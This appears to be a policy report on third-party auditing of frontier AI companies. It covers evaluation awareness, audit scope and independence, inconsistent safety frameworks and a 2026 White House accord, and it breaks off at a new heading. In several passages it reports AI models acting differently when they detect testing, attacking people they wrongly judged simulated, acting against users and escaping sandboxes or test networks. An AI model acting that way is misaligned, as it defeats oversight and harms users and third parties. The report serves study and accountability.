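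Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring whether awareness of a test affects what a model does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), an investigator at the company uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores how strongly the awareness is connected to the model's behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the transcripts from automated behavioural audits scored high enough to link the awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43 per cent is compatible with UK AISI's 96 per cent because it counts only cases in which the awareness seems to have affected a decision.

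As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The model might have become more cautious, or it might have taken more risks because it thought nothing was real. An outside auditor would therefore not know which way to correct the test results.

Models can also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. When researchers at Transluce varied this while keeping the tasks the same, the differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor who checks the written reasoning for signs of recognition may therefore find none even when the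 model has recognised the auditor.

One remedy is to study the model in real use. Chiodo wants auditors to sample its behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is not convinced, because random samples of past interactions don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Records of real use are the best evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves, but auditors would not want to wait for a real attempt at sabotage to learn whether the model is capable of it.

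If a model recognises that it is being tested, this weakens favourable findings far more than unfavourable ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in UK AISI's own tests in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. The model often reasoned that these people were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. In repeated simulations, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

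### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about scope

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) reports that the incidents had caused no massive data theft or sustained damage, according to what the companies had disclosed by then. The incidents provide a rare check on whether earlier examinations had covered the right areas. The table below compares the published scope of four of those examinations with the environments in which the companies ran such tests.

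| Earlier examination | Published scope | Did it cover these test environments? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of October 2025 | Sabotage risk from the use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Not named in the scope |
| METR's monitoring exercise at Anthropic, March 2026 | Some of the systems that monitor agents | Not established |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Agents in use inside four companies, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Not established |
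| OpenAI's security certificates | Products for customers | No |

The *Frontier Risk Report* is the least clear case. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. METR therefore knew that agents sometimes escape, but in its summary of the report it does not mention any inspection of how the four companies sealed off their cybersecurity tests. This is not enough to conclude either that METR inspected these environments and missed the weaknesses or that it never looked.

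OpenAI's incident happened in July, well after the assessed period. It also does not contradict METR's conclusion that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

Anthropic's case is more instructive, because one of its four incidents dates from January 2026, before METR's assessment began. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, and discovered the fourth incident, the one from January, in them.

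In February and March, Anthropic could have answered every question from METR honestly without mentioning the January incident, because nobody at the company knew about it. Auditors usually worry about what a company hides, but they can also miss what the company itself has failed to notice. Auditors can reduce this risk by examining how the company looks for incidents, as well as the incidents it has found. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and reported no further cases of similar or worse severity. It is encouraging that the missing incident came to light during preparations for an outside review, since this shows that assembling evidence for an auditor can expose gaps before the auditor reads any of it.

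All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's own systems and staff might not have thought to inspect the partner's work. Brundage and colleagues describe a related error, where an auditor finds the most visible product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

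An auditor who runs powerful models without their safeguards creates some risk of their own, so someone needs to check the auditor's security too. UK AISI, an outside tester, paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after an incident in its own tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It could resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

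### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still soften the findings to keep a client. In a voluntary audit, the company usually invites the auditor, agrees the scope and decides whether to invite them again. In METR's 2026 pilot, a company could leave midway without public notice. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor whose payment doesn't depend on the result may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report.

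METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still needs the companies' resources. It estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. An investigator on a small budget could hardly have analysed so much material without the credits, and OpenAI had no obligation to provide them.

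METR's need for good relations with AI companies influenced both its *Frontier Risk Report* and its Hugging Face investigation. In the investigation, its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Its motive was reasonable, since outsiders cannot investigate unless companies invite them, but readers cannot tell how much this concern softened the report.

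Evaluators who work inside a company also face social pressure. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Friday night, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The usual remedy is to rotate auditors, but frequent rotation would sacrifice some of the knowledge of the company that makes embedded evaluators useful.

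The field is also small, and many of its experts hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Such strict rules would make audits more credible but exclude some of the people best able to do them. As a compromise, a recent employee of an AI company could work as a specialist on one narrow question, under a lead auditor with no such ties.

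The White House accord calls for independent auditors or evaluators, but Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, criticises it for not defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring either a specialist firm with no other ties to it or the consultants who designed its safeguards. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent review of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. An established firm such as Schellman would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the accord does leave those questions open.

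### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the AI company, choose the auditor. The clearinghouse would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, assign one to each audit, and support the firms with fees from companies that opted in. The federation, a science policy nonprofit, compares this with crash tests for cars and independent safety tests for toys.

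Under this arrangement, a company that disliked its auditor's findings could not hire a more agreeable firm the following year. The auditor would have less reason to please the company, because its next assignment would come from the clearinghouse. New audit firms could also enter the market more easily, since they would not first need to win over one of a few large clients.

The plan has two weaknesses. Because the fees are opt-in, a company with something to hide could stay out unless customers or governments penalised it. The clearinghouse would also depend on the government, and the federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and exposed them to partisan influence. It therefore proposes that private firms carry out the audits and the government oversee them. That may protect individual audits, but a politically appointed head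 could still decide which firms to accredit. Political intervention can come quickly, as it did recently when the director of CAISI lost the job after four days.

Tech Policy Press published a plan that relies less on government. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set conditions for assessors, such as a record of testing AI systems and good internal security. An assessor's income would then no longer depend directly on one company. But if companies can stop contributing at any time, they may still have influence as a group.

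### The case for company-paid audits under professional oversight

Defenders of company-paid auditing can point to financial audit, in which companies have long paid the firms that check their accounts. In the United States, accounting scandals at Enron and other companies led Congress to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms' work and can punish firms that do poor work.

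The company still pays the auditor under this system, but the auditor now has to worry about being inspected as well as about losing the client. Suppose an auditor accepts an AI company's word that it tested a model before release and never asks for the logs. An inspector who later checked the auditor's files would see that the logs were missing, even if the company had told the truth. If the penalty for such leniency were loss of accreditation, the auditor could lose all its clients.

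Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They also favour strictly separating auditing from consulting, so that a firm does not judge safeguards it helped to design. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

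Some of these protections will be hard to apply to frontier AI. Rules in other fields often bar auditors from earning more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees from a single client. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be enough of these companies for several competing firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or having auditors do more work for other kinds of client. Audit firms would also know that an oversight board might hesitate to ban one of the few firms able to do the work.

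The most important disagreement is about how much independence each level of assurance requires. For AAL-1 and AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues accept company payment with safeguards, although they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require payment to come from another source. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line. Professional oversight can make a company-paid auditor more careful and can catch the worst failures afterwards, which may be enough if the main danger is honest error. But an auditor looking for deliberate deception should not depend on the suspected company for their income.

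## Why does passing an audit not show that a company is safe enough?

Suppose an AI company hires an auditor who has unlimited access, has no financial ties to the company and never makes a mistake. If the auditor reports that the company meets every criterion, readers can be certain that it met those criteria, within the agreed scope and on the dates in question, but they still don't know whether it is safe enough.

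1. An audit establishes whether a company met certain criteria within a certain scope.
2. In a voluntary audit, the company usually chooses or negotiates both the criteria and the scope.
3. A company can therefore pass because it is safe or because its criteria are easy to meet.
4. Someone who sees only the favourable result cannot tell which of these happened, what the auditor left out, or whether a rival with a similar result is safer.

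Companies do not always choose the criteria alone. For example, METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* itself, and a reviewer can always object that a company's rules are too lax. When auditors set the criteria, companies cannot pick easy ones. But two auditors may set different criteria, so readers may still be unable to compare the companies those auditors examined.

### An invented example

The two companies and all the figures in this example are invented. Each company has a filter meant to block prohibited requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and its own rule for how many the filter must block.

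| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prohibited requests the company requires its filter to block | 99% | 90% |
| Share the filter blocks in the company's test | 98% | 92% |
| Result against the company's own rule | Fail | Pass |
| Result against a common floor of 95% | Pass | Fail |

Company B gets the favourable report. But if the tests reflect real use, its filter lets through 800 of every 10,000 prohibited requests, four times as many as Company A's. A customer who relied on the audit results would choose the worse filter. Company A could pass next year without changing its filter, by lowering its requirement to 97 per cent. Customers who punish a failed audit without looking at the criteria give companies a reason to lower their requirements.

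The common minimum score reverses the results, but it is fair only if both percentages measure the same thing. Suppose each company tests its filter with 1,000 prohibited requests, some plain and some disguised, for instance as a scene in a novel. Company A uses 950 plain requests and 50 disguised ones. Its filter blocks all the plain ones and 30 of the disguised ones, so it scores 98 per cent. Company B uses 500 of each. Its filter blocks all the plain ones and 420 of the disguised ones, so it scores 92 per cent. If each filter blocked the same share of disguised requests in the other company's test, A would score 80 per cent on B's test and B would score 99.2 per cent on A's.

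| | Company A's filter | Company B's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's test (950 plain, 50 disguised) | 98% | 99.2% |
| Company B's test (500 plain, 500 disguised) | 80% | 92% |

Company B's filter is now better on both tests. Both filters would meet a 95 per cent floor on Company A's test and miss it on Company B's, so a floor has to specify the test as well as the percentage.

Exclusions can distort the figures just as badly. Company A might actually have sent 1,100 requests and left out 100 that the model partly answered, because its rules treat a partial answer as neither blocked nor answered. If those 100 count as failures, its score falls from 98 to about 89 per cent. An auditor who applied Company A's rules would find nothing wrong with the 98 per cent figure.

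### Different thresholds for the same danger

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks were rarely quantitative. The sections on safeguards in OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework generally do not state how reliable the safeguards must be, according to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

Companies can word similar rules on biological weapons differently. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

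METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks of twelve companies, includes OpenAI's "High" threshold. That threshold applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model that helped a student produce a small amount of a familiar poison might cross it but stay below Anthropic's threshold.

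Companies also use different baselines to decide how much of a model's help is new. In the extracts METR collected, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. For its separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Advice that a chatbot could give in 2023 would count as new help under the first two baselines but not under the third.

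Companies even describe the same people differently. A science graduate has a "basic" technical background under Anthropic's policy but is a "medium-skilled actor" under Microsoft's. An auditor could apply each company's wording correctly and still reach different conclusions about the same model.

### Different risks

The table below shows which severe risks have their own danger threshold in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025, and the version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR compared in December 2025.

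| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automation of AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned models | Yes | No, though the framework deals with safeguards against them | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |

The difference on cyberattacks already matters. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, even during development.

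If Anthropic had an equally capable model, an auditor who applied only the thresholds in its policy would find no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threats covered by Anthropic's earlier policy. Anthropic says the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, so the company may protect such a model equally well under other rules, but this audit would not show whether it does.

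OpenAI has also narrowed its own list of risks. In April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). An auditor could have criticised weak safeguards against election propaganda under the old framework but not under the new one, even if OpenAI's models had not changed.

Companies also decide which internal models to include. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements. The risk assessments it describes cover released models and "in some cases" models used inside the company. Anthropic includes an internal model in its regular risk reports if it judges that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already reported. At both companies, staff therefore decide whether to include an unreleased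 model before an auditor of these assessments sees it.

### When companies change their own rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes each version by the day it takes effect and lists the differences, so outsiders can at least follow the changes.

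In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for its more dangerous models. The only insiders the standard had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. This judgement may have been sensible, but the change meant that an auditor who found that a highly skilled employee could copy the weights would no longer have grounds to object under the standard.

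In July 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new definition, its models do not cross the threshold merely by making progress much faster than it would be without AI, as long as the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic promises a full external review when a risk report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, so the company's definition affects when this promise applies. Anthropic can invite reviewers at other times, and the trust can request a review.

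Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against the old version. The new version may be stricter, but an auditor who compares results from before and after the change will need to check whether any improvement came from changes in the company's practices or in its rules.

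Some company rules depend on what competitors do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay developing highly capable models until it has a strong safety argument. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. An auditor working inside Anthropic would have the same difficulty, because the evidence is at other companies.

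Anthropic accepts much of the argument against letting companies choose their own criteria. It says in its policy that one company's view of good risk management "may be very different from another's", and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, across all the relevant developers.

Anthropic's audit plans also show how little a pass can mean. About once a year, the company will pay for an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could pass by publishing its risk reports on time and maintaining a channel for staff complaints, even if the reports described risks that most people would find unacceptable. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of the risk reports to comment more broadly, on the quality of its reasoning and the overall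 level of risk, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

### What a common rubric can and cannot establish

The AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a common set of criteria now in use. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts shared the grading, and the institute averaged their grades. It kept 35 of the indicators from the previous edition, published in December 2025, so that readers could follow changes over time.

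| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The common list shows which gaps are widespread, which an audit of one company could not do. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. No company had tested the flagship models in the index with a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Separate audits against each company's current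 framework could have missed this change because they would have checked compliance with the new promises instead of the old ones.

Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute gives its grade as C in the table and C+ in the text. Since the last edition, a new expert had also joined the panel, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI's drop from D to F is larger, but xAI did not return the institute's survey this time, so the graders had less information.

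The index's main weakness is that it depends on what companies disclose. Only five of the nine answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish this information. It also cannot easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

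The grades are also averages, so they are unsuitable as a minimum safety standard. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing raised its overall grade despite a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Under a minimum standard, a company would have to meet each requirement separately, so good public reporting could not make up for a poorly guarded model. Auditors with inside access could make the index far more reliable by checking the same indicators at every company, but someone would still have to decide which grade was good enough.

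### The value of checking a company's own claims

Even when a company chooses the criteria, an auditor can expose false statements. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct an inaccurate statement about how it had trained a model. Expecting such questions also gives a company reason to check its facts before publishing them. Voluntary audits therefore have some value, but accurate statements don't show that the criteria are strict enough, because a company can accurately describe a weak safeguard.

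Auditors can reduce the problem by publishing measurements as well as verdicts. In the invented example, suppose a hospital wanted a filter that blocked at least 95 per cent of prohibited requests. If both companies published their figures, test sets and exclusions, the hospital could apply that limit itself and disregard Company A's failure to meet its own rule.

But this limits the argument only for readers who know what level they need and can judge whether the test is relevant. Most customers can do neither when the risk comes from biological weapons or misaligned agents. Many people whom a dangerous model might harm are not customers and have no say in which company's product others use.

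### Reasons to wait before setting a floor

People may not yet know enough to write good common criteria. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, observed that assessment methods were still evolving and that there were few outside assessors. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing its most advanced training runs. It described full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments that a risk is acceptable, as an aspiration, and it expected its guidelines to change. AI companies have an interest in delaying outside rules, but Ajeya Cotra has also doubted that the field is ready for stricter checks.

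Anthropic's experience supports some caution about putting detailed rules into common standards. Its first policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval for comprehensive testing. By October 2024, Anthropic had found that this led its teams to test often but less thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule to use 1 per cent of a model's training computation to draw out its abilities, because such specific methods could become outdated. If lawmakers had made the 2023 policy a minimum standard for all companies, they would have bound every company to rules that Anthropic wanted to replace after 13 months. However, Anthropic was judging the burden of its own rules, and an independent body might have kept the three-month interval and told the company to hire more testers.

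Pilots are worth continuing because they are a good way to discover such problems before a rule binds everyone. This explains why common criteria do not exist yet, but it does not make a favourable pilot result more meaningful in the meantime. Pilots contribute less to a future standard when companies redact the evidence or auditors publish only a combined result for several companies.

A minimum standard could also discourage companies from exceeding it. If the minimum were 95 per cent, Company A might let its filter slip from 98 per cent to save money. OpenAI's two documents show that a company can keep stricter internal rules separate from a legal minimum. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, but it could weaken those practices and still comply. Without a minimum, however, Company A could let its filter slip to 80 per cent, so this risk is mainly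 a reason to raise the minimum regularly.

A minimum standard might also reward paperwork, especially if it consists of procedures. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which argues for outside checks by licensed organisations, favours government standards that specify outcomes. Under such standards, a company with perfect paperwork but a weak filter would fail. This answers the objection when someone can measure the outcome, for example by testing the filter on an agreed set of requests. It helps much less with rare events whose likelihood is hard to measure, such as the theft of a model's weights or sabotage by an AI agent.

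### Reasons to set one early

A company that raises its standards alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic gives this as the reason for loosening its commitments in February 2026. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts that being honest about this is better than making commitments a company will not keep, but expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A minimum standard that applied to every developer would remove some of this pressure, because a company that met it would not fall behind a rival that had skipped the same work.

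A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that other high-stakes industries do not leave such judgements to the companies. Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly, and drug companies do not have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. The comparison is fair on incentives, but regulators of aircraft and drugs have had much longer to learn what to measure. Astra also shows that AI models can reach a company's highest danger threshold while the company is still revising its rules.

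OpenAI has also called for shared standards, and its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes a starting point. The plan includes evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI presents the plan only as a starting point, but an auditor could not apply it until somebody had decided what "sufficient" means.

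Even a common rule can be badly designed. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

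A weak minimum standard could do harm if meeting it brought legal benefits. In the system that Fathom supports, companies that volunteer for verification gain legal clarity and a trusted mark. If a court took the mark as proof of reasonable care, a person harmed by a company's model might find it harder to win compensation than if no audit had taken place. This risk applies to common standards as well as to standards that companies choose for themselves. A common minimum standard makes companies comparable, but passing shows that a company is safe enough only if the standard is high enough and covers the risks that matter.

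The strongest reasons for delay apply to how high to set a minimum standard, and much less to how companies measure their performance. METR found that all twelve frameworks it compared covered safeguards for released models and eleven covered the security of model weights, so companies already agree on many of the subjects a minimum standard would include. They could adopt the same test sets, exclusion rules and baseline year before anyone set a pass mark. OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026. With comparable figures from several companies, those setting the first pass mark could see which levels companies already reach and how much risk remains at each.

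## What obliges a company to hire an auditor and act on the findings?

Good audit criteria help only if companies commission audits and act on the findings. A few laws require outside checks. Elsewhere, companies hire auditors and respond to them because they have promised to or because it is good for business. In the United States, the most important promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

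### The four layers of the accord

The accord's name can mislead, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the accord is simply about advanced AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, did not sign.

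The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
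2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord therefore includes a promise to act on findings. Suppose an outside evaluator discovers that a company's closed environment for testing its models' hacking skills still has a working internet connection. The evaluator tells the board committee, which should have the connection closed. But the company decides whether this counts as a problem, how soon to fix it and whether the fix is good enough. If the committee lets the tests continue for three months because a launch is near, the evaluator has no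 one outside the company to report to under the accord.

The accord also has no penalties. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers includes a public report, or even an announcement that an audit took place, and none requires a company to delay a release or halt a training run after a bad finding. The accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor.

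### The deadlines of December and January

The September text contained no dates. The week after the signing, Trump announced a government task force on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's (2026) *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

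On 3 December, the task force met the companies and they agreed on the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates from a White House statement. The statement names SpaceX, while the September accord named xAI, and Musk runs both companies.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left to each company |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
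| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, what the auditor examines, when the work ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The dates in the roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | What the committee does if it finds a breach |

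Each company writes its own "minimum internal standards", so they don't set a common safety floor. One company might require two engineers to approve any internet connection for a test of hacking skills, while another might require one engineer to approve it and log it. Both would meet the January deadline, and an auditor could find both fully compliant.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors would presumably apply. An auditor hired early might be asked to help write the standards, and would then be judging their own work. The board committee is to meet by the day the standards are due. If a company adopts its standards on 28 January and the committee meets on the 30th, the committee can confirm that the standards exist but can hardly tell whether anyone follows them.

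The committee will probably not have an audit report by then either. Even an AAL-1 audit, the least demanding of the four grades that Brundage and colleagues proposed, takes at least a few weeks. As Stan points out, the companies have not agreed on a deadline for any auditor to finish. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December and receive the first findings in 2028.

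The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls work. Under the December statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety". A firm that only tests models might fit the December description without looking at the controls.

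### Auditors already hired

OpenAI has the clearest claim to have met the auditor deadline early. It says the four embedded assessments announced in November fulfil the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. None of the assessments focuses on the security controls that should stop a model from breaking out of a test, a danger the accord explicitly mentions. OpenAI can still say it has kept its promise, because the accord does not specify how much of a company's controls the outsiders have to examine.

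Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture eleven days before the accord and gave a METR team employee-like access about two weeks after it. Either arrangement might satisfy the commitment to hire an auditor. It is less clear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had chosen auditors by early December, or which ones.

The accord mostly confirmed plans already under way at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both promised earlier in September to host evaluators. It may make more difference to the other four.

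### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The White House has tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, including to test their models, protect the weights and report publicly on safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI ethics, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what all sixteen had done by 31 December 2024.

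The researchers split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers found no such evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the promises' vague wording. For example, it is hard to decide when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

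OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple came last at 13 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The results for individual indicators are more useful than the totals:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
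| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |

Protection of model weights was among the weakest areas. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it, and none got a full score. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Nor does a high score prove that the promise changed what the company did. OpenAI, for example, would probably have described the abilities of its new models even if it had not promised the White House that it would.

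The scores are now out of date. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a US government institute test their models, but by May 2026 five developers did. Companies have moved backwards in other respects, and the Future of Life Institute found that some had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause.

The study's main criticism of the 2023 scheme, that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, is still relevant. The accord does better, since the task force has met the signatories and the White House has published dates that outsiders can check. Wang and colleagues also recommended that, six months after making its commitments, each company publish a report on what it had done about each one. For the accord, that would be at the end of March 2027, but the signatories have not promised one.

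The researchers also warned against having companies with very different businesses make the same promises. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights largely did not develop models. The accord could have the same problem with Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

### What companies did about outsiders' findings

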